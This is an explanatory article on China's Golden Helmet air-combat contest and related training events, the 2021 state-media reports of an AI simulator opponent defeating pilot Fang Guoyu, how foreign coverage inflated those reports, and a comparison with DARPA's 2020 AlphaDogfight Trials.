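# The Chinese Air Force's Golden Helmet Contest and the 2021 Reports of AI Beating Its Pilots

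## What are the Golden Helmet and Golden Dart contests?

Golden Helmet (金头盔) is an air-combat contest that the People's Liberation Army Air Force (PLAAF), China's air force, has run for its fighter pilots since 2011. The best pilots win an award of the same name, which is prestigious enough that in June 2021 a PLAAF pilot conveyed the skill of an AI opponent in a simulator by likening it to a "digital 'Golden Helmet' pilot". Golden Dart (金飞镖), which began in 2014, is the equivalent contest for crews who attack targets on the ground or at sea.

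The PLAAF set up the contests because its pilots had long trained from scripts. In *中國大陸解放軍空軍實戰化訓練觀察與研究*, 蕭 (2025), a lieutenant colonel in Taiwan's air force, traces the practice to the PLAAF's Soviet schooling. A senior pilot on the ground told the pilots in the air where to fly and which manoeuvres to make. This shortened training for an air force that needed many pilots, and it kept everyone to the commander's plan. It also suited the fighters of the time. Most could fight only within visual range, close enough to see the opponent, and needed a controller with ground radar to guide them there.

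That reason weakened after 1992, when China acquired Su-27 fighters from Russia, and weakened further with its own J-10. These aircraft have the radar and missiles to fight beyond visual range. Once the opponent is on the pilot's own radar, the pilot knows more than the person in the tower, and orders from the ground tend to arrive too late. The scripts had another drawback. In *The PLA Air Force's Four Key Training Brands*, a 2018 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research body that works from open sources, Jana Allen and Kenneth Allen write that heavily scripted events let units perform for senior leaders but did little to prepare them for war.

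The PLAAF's remedy was free air combat (自由空战), meaning mock combat in which pilots choose their own manoeuvres. Chase, Allen and Purser (2016), in *Overview of People's Liberation Army Air Force "Elite Pilots"*, a study for the RAND Corporation, date the proposal to 2009 and the first new training programmes to 2010. By 2011 the practice had reached all units, according to the Chinese military magazine they cite. Controllers could still steer pilots into the engagement zone, but they stopped giving step-by-step instructions once the fight began. Pilots still had to keep to the tactics in their regulations.

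### How Golden Helmet works

The PLAAF normally holds the contest in November or December at its Dingxin Test and Training Base, in the Gobi Desert in Gansu province, and it usually lasts about ten days. The base is far from any large population, so the air force can fire live weapons and jam radars and radios there. Units from across the country send pilots in J-10s, J-11s, Su-30s and JH-7s. Older J-7s and J-8s took part in earlier years but no longer do.

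Chase and colleagues relay an official account of a 2012 round. Two fighters flew to the combat zone at different heights, each under instructions from its own ground headquarters. When they arrived, the instructions ended and the pilots fought at close range using their own tactics. The round lasted about two minutes, and command posts at several levels of the air force watched it live. Later contests added two-against-two fights, in which a pilot has to work with a wingman.

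Because the missiles are simulated, flight recordings make it possible to establish who would have hit whom. PLAAF aircraft carry a flight-parameter recorder, or *feican* (飞参), that stores more than 70 sets of data on the controls, the engine and the state of the aircraft. Air combat manoeuvring instrumentation (ACMI) goes further, using an external pod to log the aircraft's attitude throughout the flight, the timing and path of each simulated shot, and the radio talk. After landing, a computer merges the logs of all the aircraft and replays the fight as an animation. Without such records, 蕭 notes, pilots have to reconstruct the fight from memory, and their versions often disagree. By his account, China began developing its own ACMI system in 2000, based on the American model, and the PLAAF introduced it in 2014.

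A panel of senior officers and professors judges the rounds from the recorded data, and the pilots also review one another's flying. 蕭 found no official rulebook and pieced the scoring together from publicity material. Effective attacks seem to earn points, and the point totals seem to decide who gets a Golden Helmet. Winners may wear a gold-coloured helmet on duty, and their aircraft carry the contest's logo. The best unit wins the Skyhawk Cup (天鹰杯).

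Allen and Allen compiled these figures for the first seven contests:

| Contest | Pilots taking part | Golden Helmets awarded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | unknown | 10 |
| November 2012 | 108 | 11 |
| November 2013 | 123 | 9 |
| September 2014 | 170 | 6 |
| November–December 2015 | 160 | 12 |
| December 2016 | 150 | 6 |
| November 2017 | 100 | 6 |

The numbers in the table are approximate. Chase and colleagues give about 100 pilots for the first contest, 128 for 2013 and 162 for 2015. Fewer than 60 people won the 60 awards, since three pilots had already won twice by 2014. Still, the table shows roughly how hard the award is to win. About one entrant in ten won it in 2012, and about one in 28 in 2014.

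The story of one winner, Ji Chao, shows what the PLAAF wants from the contest. Ji, deputy chief of staff of a brigade in southern China, concluded after a heavy defeat in air combat that a good aircraft was no use without good tactics. Ji compared flying one that way to "driving a race car on a road with a speed limit". In 2016 Ji finished converting to a new Chinese-built aircraft, worked out several sets of tactics and entered Golden Helmet. Ji deduced the opponents' positions from incomplete radar information, changed tactics in mid-fight, and won 22:0 and 32:0. Those scores must be points, not aircraft shot down, because so few aircraft fly in a round. The story comes from Chinese official media, which Allen and Allen do not consider impartial, and it reads like a model soldier's tale. Allen and Allen find it telling that a pilot improvised and the PLAAF publicised it with approval.

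### From duels to missions

The first contest matched each aircraft only against its own type. Sources disagree about when that changed. Chase and colleagues date both fights between different types and two-on-two fights to 2012. Allen and Allen date fights between different types to 2015, but they refer specifically to small-team contests, so mixed types may have been introduced in single duels first and in team fights three years later. Fighting other types gives pilots practice against opponents that turn tighter or have better radar than their own aircraft. A Chinese commentator named the Su-30 and the American F-15 as aircraft the pilots should learn to face.

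The PLAAF relaxed its safety rules over the same years, letting aircraft come as close as 50 metres to each other. By 2013 the contest included fights beyond visual range and some electronic warfare.

The scoring created a harder problem. The Diplomat's *Right Thinking and Self-Criticisms* (2021) reports that until 2017, a pilot who could not shoot down his opponent would often flee until time ran out and take a tie. Rounds could be as short as two minutes, so this was probably not very difficult. Fleeing made sense under the contest's rules, but it was bad training because a defending fighter that flees in wartime saves itself but leaves whatever it was guarding open to attack.

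The PLAAF dealt with this by giving each side a role. According to Allen and Allen, the red side became the attackers and the blue side the defenders in 2016. Previously, the colours had only distinguished the teams. Pilots now had to complete a mission, and shooting down the opponent was only a means to that end, so an attacker who fled would fail. The Diplomat dates the change to 2017. The PLAAF may have introduced the roles in 2016 and built them into the awards in 2017, since completing tasks counted towards winning that year. Red Sword, a much larger PLAAF exercise, followed the same logic in 2016. A brigade famous for its air combat shot down enemy aircraft but still scored poorly because the attackers had hit the site it was supposed to protect.

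The 2017 contest also brought close combat between four aircraft and fewer orders from the ground. Units could choose what some of their fighters carried under the wings, and the organisers lifted limits on those fighters' jamming. By 2020 early-warning aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct fighters from the air, had joined the fights along with specialised jamming aircraft. This pushed the combat far beyond visual range. In August 2021 the PLAAF for the first time put different aircraft types and pilots from different units into one formation, and it staged fights of four against two. 蕭 thinks these fights were mostly for demonstration and experiment.

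The Diplomat calls the 2021 contest the tenth, but a yearly series that began in 2011 would have reached its eleventh by then. Allen and Allen number the 2017 contest the seventh, which fits a yearly count. Janes (2020), the defence publisher, mentions winners from 2018 and says the contest had taken place every year since 2011. Either the PLAAF skipped 2019 or 2020, which no source reports, or The Diplomat's count is one short. A miscount seems likelier, but Janes published in November 2020, around when the contest usually takes place, so its report doesn't show whether there was one that year.

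### Golden Dart and the other training events

Golden Dart tests whether a crew can get through air defences and hit a target at the first attempt. Crews plan their own route and fly low, where hills and the curve of the earth hide them from radar. They must strike at a set time while air-defence troops on the ground play the enemy. If a threat forces them to evade, they must return to their route and schedule. They get one pass and one shot, and a miss scores zero however well they flew beforehand.

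The first Golden Dart followed directly on Golden Helmet in September 2014, and 12 crews won awards from a field of about 300 people. The contest changes location more than Golden Helmet does. It was held over the sea off the east coast in 2015 and in Changchun, in the north-east, in April 2018, when more than 200 pilots flew by day and night and attacked with live weapons. Bombers such as the H-6 take part, as do fighters that can carry bombs. Four pilots from a unit that flies the J-10B won the team prize in 2020, according to the Zhengzhou news site zynews.cn (2021). A profile by 81.cn (2022), the Chinese military's news site, describes how the pilot Yan Zhixian prepared for the 2021 contest. Yan was nearly "knocked out" several times in practice, and worked out how to get the best from a new fighter's defences against jamming only in the last days before the contest. In the deciding run,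 Yan flew through the jamming, straight past the opponent, and won.

Some pilots have won both awards, and the PLAAF likes to present them as all-rounders. It groups the two contests with larger exercises under the label of training "brands". Allen and Allen counted four brands in 2018. 蕭 lists five:

- Blue Shield, from 2002, trains ground-based air defence.
- Red Sword, from 2007 by 蕭's dating, sets large mixed forces against each other without a script.
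- Golden Helmet, from 2011, covers air-to-air combat.
- Golden Dart, from 2014, covers attacks on surface targets.
- Qingdian (擎电), announced in 2019, covers electronic warfare.

The PLAAF has published nothing more about Qingdian since 2019, and 蕭 suspects that it has become part of the other exercises.

Little is public about Golden Helmet after 2021. 蕭 looked for descriptions of the 2022 and 2023 contests and found none. Chinese media still mention winners, but usually without dates. According to 环球网's *直击歼-20战机实战化训练 近距离感受王牌部队空中铁拳*, a brigade that now flies the J-20, China's stealth fighter, had entered the PLAAF's air-combat assessments eight times and come first as a unit five times, and four of its pilots had won a total of five Golden Helmets. Any of those wins could predate 2021. Golden Dart was still running in 2023, when the bomber pilot Wei Xing won the award for the third time,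 and for the first time as captain, according to an interview by 郭 and 王 (2025), *即将“首秀”阅兵场,三获“金飞镖”荣誉飞行员*.

### How much the contests teach

The strongest argument for the contests is that they changed what the PLAAF expects of its pilots. Allen and Allen saw pilots gradually gaining autonomy, with fewer orders from the ground, more choice over weapons, and room for someone like Ji Chao to change tactics in flight. They also found the PLAAF more willing than before to admit its failings. After the 2016 contest, official media reported shortcomings in radars, missiles and electronic-warfare equipment, and wrote that some pilots lacked initiative, used tactics haphazardly or lost their nerve under pressure.

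But Allen and Allen also concluded in 2018 that pilots apparently could not yet manoeuvre at will. A manoeuvre that succeeds at Dingxin goes to an operational unit or a test base for review, and is then written into a regulation before it reaches the rest of the force. This can take several months to a year or more, and most pilots keep using the old manoeuvre in the meantime.

Units can also train specifically for the contest. A regiment from north-east China that did badly in 2011 spent the next year studying its own videos and flight data, and won a unit award in 2012. The PLAAF may have hoped for this, or the regiment may have neglected everything the contest did not cover. In August 2014, after five months of preparation, two naval pilots beat Golden Helmet winners in two-minute fights over the sea. Allen and Allen suspect that they, too, had trained for the event. PLAAF headquarters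 seems to have recognised the problem, because in 2014 it picked entrants at random instead of letting units send their favourites, and about half the entrants were newcomers. 蕭 nevertheless infers from the repeat winners that units generally send chosen competitors, which makes the results a poor guide to the average pilot.

In a 2015 exercise with Thailand, which offers a rare outside check, Chinese J-11As did clearly better than Thai Gripens within visual range but lost badly beyond it. The Gripen's better equipment explains part of the defeat. 蕭 suggests that contest-driven training explains some of the rest, since Chinese pilots had practised the close fights that Golden Helmet rewarded. That explanation is only partial, because the contest already included some combat beyond visual range. But the PLAAF later added early-warning aircraft and jamming to the contest, which fits the idea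 that it saw a weakness there.

Part of the 2021 contest was political. The organisers set up a temporary Communist Party branch, held meetings on the international situation and the need to prepare for war, and apparently had pilots conduct self-criticisms. The Diplomat considers these efforts of dubious value, but says they would hurt the pilots' skills only if they replaced flying, which it considers unlikely.

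蕭, an officer whose service might have to fight these pilots, judges that free air combat is a small part of PLAAF flying and that, by the standards of Taiwan's air force, it improves individual skill but is not realistic training for war. 蕭 still considers it a major change of outlook for pilots who were used to waiting for orders from the ground, and credits that change, more than anything else, with the PLAAF's progress.

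## What did the 2021 reports say about AI beating Chinese pilots?

On 12 June 2021 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, reported that an AI opponent had "shot down" Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot in a brigade under the Central Theater Command, one of China's five regional commands. The fight took place in a simulator on the ground, not in the Golden Helmet contest, though a PLAAF pilot likened the AI to a Golden Helmet winner. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, repeated the story in English early the next week.

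Most foreign accounts relied on Global Times. Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights* and Tate's Janes article, *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, appear to have used PLA Daily directly. Both contain details that the others lack.

### Fang's fights

The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* has the longest extracts from Global Times. In them, Fang recalls that the AI was not difficult to beat at first, but it gathered data from every session and became harder to beat. Fang then devised a new tactic and won narrowly. In the next session, the AI used the same tactic against him, and he lost.

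A margin is odd in a fight that ends in a shoot-down. The simulator may have awarded points, as Golden Helmet seems to do, or Fang may just have come close to losing. It's also unclear whether the AI kept winning. Tate writes that Fang was ultimately unable to defeat the machine, which suggests it did, but the extracts from Global Times describe only one defeat.

Du Jianfeng, who commanded the brigade, praised the AI opponent for skilful flying and "errorless" tactical decisions. Its decisions can't have been errorless for the whole period, since Fang had beaten it several times. Defense Mirror's *Chinese Air Force Pilots Pit their Skills against AI Opponents* reports that Du also said the brigade had been making simulated and AI-assisted training part of its daily routine in recent years. The War Zone inferred that the AI opponent had been in use for years, but Du's remark covers simulators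 in general, so the AI opponent could have been much newer.

The War Zone found it interesting that official newspapers would publicise a top pilot's defeat. Fang's reported loss is only weak evidence that the account is accurate. Armed forces rarely publicise their losses, but this one also advertised a Chinese simulator, and the story resembles that of Ji Chao, the Golden Helmet winner whom official media showed learning from a heavy defeat. Better evidence is that the feat was technically possible. Ten months earlier, an American program had beaten an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials.

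### The link to Golden Helmet

Only one remark by Fang connects the reports with the contest. He told PLA Daily that the AI opponent was "like a digital 'Golden Helmet' pilot" that was very good at learning and reviewing. He added, "The move with which you defeated it today will be in its hands tomorrow." Business Insider quoted both sentences and correctly explained the reference to the contest. The War Zone and Defense Mirror, which followed Global Times, didn't include the comparison, so Global Times may have left it out.

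Fang himself had probably not won a Golden Helmet. PLA Daily would have had every reason to mention the award next to his remark, and neither Business Insider nor Tate mentions it. Tate calls him the winner of an "air combat assessment exercise", and The War Zone describes him as a top performer in a recent exercise with real aircraft. That exercise could have been Golden Helmet or, equally, a smaller event within Fang's brigade or command. 环球网 used a similar term, air-combat assessments, when it listed a J-20 brigade's unit victories alongside its Golden Helmets.

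None of these accounts places the AI opponent in the contest, which pilots fly in real aircraft.

### A sparring partner

A second pilot can fly the enemy aircraft in a simulator, but this takes up two people's time. A program with fixed rules frees the second pilot, but once a pilot finds a manoeuvre that beats it, the same manoeuvre will work every time. Training then becomes scripted in another way, and the PLAAF had been trying to get away from scripted training since 2009. An opponent that learns the pilot's own tactics can't keep being beaten the same way. PLA Daily presented this as a main benefit, since pilots had to keep finding new tactics to win, and Du called it "sharpening the sword".

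PLA Daily also mentioned lower costs and less risk, but those come from using a simulator, with or without AI. AI adds an opponent that is available at any hour without taking another pilot away from other work.

Each session also produces data that can help both the pilots and the program. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes an air force simulator centre where flight-data curves and a tactical assessment appear on a screen right after a virtual fight, though Fang's brigade may have had nothing so advanced in 2021. The idea of using training data to build better AI has lasted. An expert quoted in Liang's *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* (2026) thought that data from newer virtual training could support the development of AI pilots.

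An unnamed Chinese military expert told Global Times that AI could one day advise pilots in the cockpit, assessing the whole battlefield and calculating the best options faster than a human brain could. Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20, had made a similar suggestion in 2020. This would be harder than flying the enemy aircraft in a simulator, because a simulator can give a program the exact position of every aircraft, while an AI adviser in a real fighter would have to work from incomplete radar information, often under jamming.

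Guy Snodgrass, a retired US Navy commander and former instructor at TOPGUN, the navy's school for fighter tactics, questioned even the training value. He told Business Insider that if the AI opponent did not fight realistically, "you're really just training human operators to fight AI". No air force had autonomous fighters in 2021, so Chinese pilots might get better at a kind of combat that existed only in the simulator. But Snodgrass thought a faithful simulator would be "pretty good", because pilots could practice air combat far more cheaply and at lower risk than in real aircraft. He also pointed out that the AI needs feedback and improves by fighting pilots, and that its developers could later try it in a crewed fighter.

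The AI opponent reportedly learned by copying pilots, which bears on this objection. Such a program will probably fight more like a human than one that has developed its own style. But the pilots it copied were Chinese, and a PLAAF pilot needs to prepare for American or Taiwanese pilots, who have different aircraft and tactics. An opponent that has learned only from Fang's brigade would mostly give the brigade practice against itself. The first Golden Helmet contest had a similar weakness because its duels were between aircraft of the same type.

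### How a program could repeat a pilot's move

Fang's tactic reappeared in the next session. A program could reproduce a tactic that quickly in at least three ways, some requiring much more sophistication than others.

The simplest is a library of recorded tactics. The simulator saves Fang's winning flight, and software or an engineer cuts it into manoeuvres. The library stores each manoeuvre with the situation in which it worked, such as the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and heights, and the directions they were pointing. In a later fight, the program finds the stored situation most like the current one and flies the matching manoeuvre. One example is enough, but the developers would need a good measure of which situations are alike and some way to adjust the manoeuvre when the opponent reacts differently from last time.

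Imitation learning uses recorded flights to train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Each moment of a recording is an example that pairs a situation with the pilot's action. Training adjusts the numbers until the network's output in each situation is close to what the pilot did. This takes many flights by good pilots. If the developers already had a thousand recorded fights, Fang's new one would make up only about 0.1% of the examples, and they would have to give it extra weight for the network to use his tactic the next time. Small errors can also carry the aircraft into situations that no pilot ever recorded, so the network has no examples to follow. Imitation alone also tends to produce a program about as good as the pilots it copies, so it would not easily produce one that beats the best of them.

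Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. The developers don't need to show the program how to fly. They might set a reward of +1 for shooting down the opponent and −1 for losing its own aircraft, perhaps with small rewards along the way for getting behind the opponent. The program tries out actions, and training makes those that lead to high rewards more likely. The aim is to find the policy, meaning the rule for choosing an action in each situation, with the highest expected value of

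$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This can take thousands or even millions of fights, far more than Fang could fly, so the program would have to practise mainly against other programs or copies of itself, in a simulation that runs much faster than real time. Developers could add Fang's tactic by building a practice opponent that uses it. But training against a tactic mainly produces a way to beat it, and Fang described the AI opponent using the tactic itself. Taken literally, his story fits a library better than it fits reinforcement learning alone.

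That is only a weak inference, because developers often combine methods. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat top players of the board game Go, first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. There are also more ordinary explanations for what happened to Fang. An engineer could have programmed his move by hand between sessions, or the AI opponent may have had the move all along and Fang only recognised it after he had used it himself. The published accounts don't include the training method, the time between the two sessions or recordings of both fights, all of which would be needed to choose between these explanations.

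Chinese engineers were working on opponents of this kind before 2021. In *Intelligent virtual training partner in embedded training system of fighter*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2019) presented a prototype from the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute, part of the state-owned manufacturer AVIC. An embedded training system runs on board a fighter, so the pilot flies a real aircraft against a virtual enemy. The prototype combined reinforcement learning with a neural network and fuzzy inference, which applies rules to loosely bounded ideas such as "close" or "fast". Chen and colleagues planned for it to keep improving by fighting pilots and itself. They wanted to use the training sessions to test the technology, then use it in uncrewed combat aircraft if it ever matched or surpassed human pilots.

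They cite a 2014 Chinese paper on generating intelligent virtual opponents and several from 2017 and 2018 on reinforcement learning for air combat. The developers of the AI opponent in Fang's simulator could therefore have drawn on earlier research. But nothing connects the Chengdu prototype with that simulator, which the brigade developed with research institutes that PLA Daily did not name.

### What the newspapers left out

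The published accounts lack most of the information needed to judge how good the AI opponent was:

- **The number of fights and the win rate.** Fang won several early fights and a narrow one later, then lost at least once. This would fit a program that beat the brigade's pilots one time in ten, or nine times in ten.
- **The aircraft.** EurAsian Times noticed that Global Times did not identify the type. If the AI opponent had a more agile fighter than Fang, it could have won without better tactics.
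- **The weapons and the range.** Tate infers from the context that these were mainly close-range fights, either with short-range missiles such as the PL-10 or with cannon only.
- **The sensors.** A human pilot can lose sight of an opponent. A program that always receives the opponent's exact position and speed has a large advantage, especially at close range.
- **The developers and the scale.** Without the names of the institutes, outsiders can't look up their other work. It is also unclear whether any other brigade had the AI opponent.

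If Tate is right about the range, Fang's fights resembled the close-range duels of the early Golden Helmet contests more than the 2020 contest, in which early-warning and jamming aircraft took part. Fighting at a distance is a separate problem for AI, and Chinese researchers were still publishing methods for it in 2026, such as the one in *An autonomous decision-making method for beyond visual range air combat* by Lv, Wang and colleagues.

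### How the story grew

Within weeks, reports of AI beating one named pilot had grown into reports of it beating many. A newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Schneier's *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (2021), said the system had shot down "several PLA pilots" in a handful of virtual exercises. ANI's *The PLA seeks greater intelligence* (2021) reported that the AI opponent shot down Fang more than once and beat humans "on numerous occasions", but it also warned that Chinese media tend to hype the country's technology. EurAsian Times wrote that AI had outperformed many of the air force's pilots.

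OECD's *Chinese AI Fighter Pilots Routinely Defeat Human Pilots in Simulated Dogfights* (2021), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, made the strongest claim. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", describes the AI as "consistently" outperforming humans. "Several" is a reasonable guess, because PLA Daily wrote that pilots, in the plural, had to find new tactics, so Fang is unlikely to have been the only one who lost. "Routinely" and "consistently" would need a win rate to support them, and neither Chinese newspaper seems to have published one.

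The Georgetown newsletter also changed the expert's speculation about AI advisers, describing it as a sign of plans to put AI into future fighters. But it said the system appeared to be used only for training.

Other outlets obscured the fact that the fights took place in a simulator. Boing Boing's *AI fighter pilots dogfighting with humans in the skies over China* (2021) placed them in the air in its headline. It also wrongly described Golden Helmet, a contest, as an elite squadron like the Blue Angels or Thunderbirds, which are American display teams. A news article reposted as Defence Hub's *China unleash AI fighter jets capable of shooting down real pilots* referred to AI jets and put "Better than humans" in its headline. Al Jundi, a military magazine from the United Arab Emirates, then presented much the same boast as a direct quotation from the Chinese military. Fang and Du had praised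 the AI as a training opponent, but neither is on record as calling it better than human pilots.

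## How does the Chinese claim compare with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials?

AlphaDogfight makes the Chinese claim plausible but can't confirm it. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator while the public watched online. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for experimental research for the Pentagon, sponsored the contest, and both the organisers and the runner-up have published detailed accounts. No published account of Fang Guoyu's defeat is nearly as detailed.

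### How AlphaDogfight worked

DARPA wanted pilots to trust AI with the flying so they could focus on directing several aircraft at once. Its Air Combat Evolution programme was meant to achieve this in real aircraft. AlphaDogfight came first, to test whether AI could learn close-range combat and to attract developers from outside the usual defence companies. The eight teams ranged from major contractors to a firm of four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

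The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives APL's account. At the final, the teams' programs fought APL's programs on the first day and each other on the second. The best four entered a knockout on the third day, and Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the last round. Heron's program, Falco, then fought an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the US Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

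Each fight matched one simulated F-16 against another, with guns only. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the rules from the point of view of Lockheed's team. No one had to pull a trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance $d$ of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

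$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

A hit from 1,000 feet did damage twice as fast as one from 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or its altitude fell below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither had lost after 300 seconds.

The simulation gave every program the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, without the errors a real sensor would make.

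### How the programs learned

Both finalists used reinforcement learning. An untrained program almost never points its aircraft at the opponent, so it would learn very little if it were rewarded only for hits. Lockheed's team added smaller rewards, such as one for getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. It trained three policies this way. One tried to reach a position behind the opponent from which it couldn't be shaken off, and the other two went for shots, one more aggressively than the other. A fourth network chose between them ten times a second. Each policy took up to a month to train, and the fourth network took up to a week.

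Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 different programs. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* mentions "billions of dogfights", but also 4 billion training examples and the equivalent of 30 years' flying. These can't all be right, because 4 billion one-minute fights would amount to about 7,600 years of flying. The examples were probably single moments rather than whole fights, since Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second and 4 billion adjustments would amount to about 13 years of flying.

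Falco won most of its fights against Banger in the first passes, when the two aircraft flew at each other head-on. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credited its smooth control, which kept the opponent in the cone, while rivals that adjusted their controls more often repeatedly slipped off target. Fortune (2020) reported that Falco won all five rounds in under two minutes, presumably meaning two minutes each, since Aviation Week gives ten minutes for the whole match.

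Fang's AI opponent reportedly used his own tactic against him in the next session, but the organisers of AlphaDogfight did not let the programs learn during the event, so only Banger could adapt. In the fifth fight he took the combat down to the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier programs had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had fixed this, and Banger lost again, though he lasted longer. AlphaDogfight is therefore good evidence that a program could have beaten Fang by 2021, but hardly any evidence that one could have learned his tactic by the next session.

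### Objections and replies

Critics objected most to Falco's perfect information, which APL itself lists among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". Two aircraft that meet head-on are in gun range for about three seconds, according to a US Navy squadron commander who analysed the fights in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. In that time a pilot has to judge the distance, the opponent's path and how far ahead to aim, without colliding. Exact numbers make this far easier. APL tried to compensate by enlarging the enemy aircraft in Banger's virtual-reality headset and adding a marker that pointed to it when it was out of view. This made him unlikely to lose sight of Falco, but he still had to read a display. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the eight teams, also noted that fighter pilots don't usually train in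 virtual reality.

The head-on attacks were also unfamiliar to Banger. To avoid collisions, American training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on gun shots. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Falco's attacks would be legitimate in a war, where the rules would not apply. But years of obeying them had given Banger habits that Falco didn't have, and he said Falco exploited them.

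It is less clear whether such attacks would be wise in a war. Falco made 15 valid gun attacks on Banger, who made none, so its aggression did it no harm against him. Against Lockheed's program, which shot back, Falco often survived the first exchange with little health left. That counts as a win in a contest, but a real pilot or air force might not see it as one. Pope and colleagues argued that their own, more cautious program would suit situations where survival comes first. Still, Banger said he would "love" to have an uncrewed aircraft take that shot for him.

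Banger, the human pilot, had the unrealistic advantage of flying from a chair, where he felt no g-forces. The last fight included a long turn at 9 g, nine times the normal force of gravity. The Navy commander once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Banger would probably have done worse in that fight in a real aircraft.

The contest also had no missiles, no radar and no second opponent. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed an autonomy laboratory at Duke University, told FedScoop that it was "totally AI theater". The broadcast certainly was theatrical, as APL modelled it on sports television, with a studio and commentators. But DARPA had chosen the dogfight because it was narrow. Tim Grayson, who ran the responsible office, called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well". Trevithick (2020) reported in *AI Claims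 "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* that Javorsek accepted that dogfights were becoming less likely and described them as a "gateway" to harder missions. Javorsek also limited his claim about the result to "this limited environment". That seems fair, since the score shows that AI could fly and aim better than a very good pilot under these rules, and DARPA claimed little more.

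### The two cases side by side

| | AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | PLAAF simulator, reported June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attract AI developers and win pilots' trust | Train a brigade's pilots |
| Human opponent | "Banger", an F-16 weapons instructor | Fang Guoyu, and probably others in his brigade |
| Number of fights | Five | Unpublished |
| Rules | One against one, guns only, identical F-16s | Unpublished; probably close range |
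| Published method | Detailed for Lockheed, in outline for Heron | None |
| Public viewing | Live on YouTube | None reported |
| Independent witnesses | Seven rival teams, journalists and the online audience | None reported |

The witnesses matter because APL worked for DARPA, which wanted the contest to succeed. The losing teams would have had reason to complain if Heron's program had received special treatment, and anyone can still watch the recording. In the Chinese case, the only people quoted about the fights are the pilot, his commander and others in the same armed forces.

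### What a 5–0 score can prove

Even a well-documented score can mislead. Suppose that Falco had a fixed chance $p$ of beating Banger in each fight, and that no fight affected another. The chance of five wins in a row would be $p^5$. The lowest win rate that fits the result with 95% confidence is the one at which a 5–0 score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

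So the true win rate would be above about 55%, which is much less impressive than 5–0 sounds. Heron's program lost four of its 20 fights against Lockheed's, and a program that loses one fight in five would still win 5–0 about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

The fights weren't independent, though. The same man flew all five, with the same training habits and the same unfamiliar headset. Any weakness that lost him the first fight probably hurt him in the others too. He also changed his tactics, so his chances may have differed from one fight to the next.

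The problem is worse for estimating what share of F-16 pilots Falco would beat, because the sample is then one pilot. The same formula with one win instead of five gives a lower limit of only 5%. Five fights against five randomly chosen pilots would have been much better evidence about pilots in general. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0 at the event. The graduate was probably Banger again, so this result would add a second program to the evidence but leave the sample at one pilot.

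The Chinese reports don't give the number of fights or wins, so even this rough calculation isn't possible for them. The AI opponent was also reportedly improving from session to session, so it had no single win rate to estimate. PLA Daily may also have picked Fang's defeat because it made a good story.

### What outside analysts made of the comparison

The War Zone found Fang's experience "extremely similar" to the outcome of AlphaDogfight. It concluded that the technology was well within AI's publicly known capabilities, but stressed that every detail came from Chinese state media. The Georgetown newsletter likewise cited the 5–0 result as a reason not to dismiss the claim, which is as much as the comparison can support.

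Business Insider's main contribution was Guy Snodgrass's doubt about training against an AI that fights unrealistically. Falco is a good example, because a pilot who practised against it every day would become very good at surviving head-on gun attacks, which human opponents rarely attempt.

### China's closer equivalents

The PLA has contests that resemble AlphaDogfight more than Golden Helmet does. Marcus Clay, an analyst at CASI, described several in a 2020 article for The Diplomat, *The PLA's AI Competitions*. The PLAAF's engineering university ran an "Intelligent Aerospace" challenge for drones, which drew about 100 teams in 2018 and 112 in 2019. The teams came from military and civilian institutions, and their drones had to recognise and strike targets, avoid collisions and fight each other two against two. Another PLAAF series, "Unmanned Dominance", was for drone swarms, and its winners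 reportedly got priority in the air force's early equipment research.

Like AlphaDogfight, these events test engineers' work and bring new developers to the military, while Golden Helmet tests pilots. The resemblance to AlphaDogfight may be partly deliberate, as Clay noticed that between contests the swarm challenge's social media account covered almost every American military move in AI.

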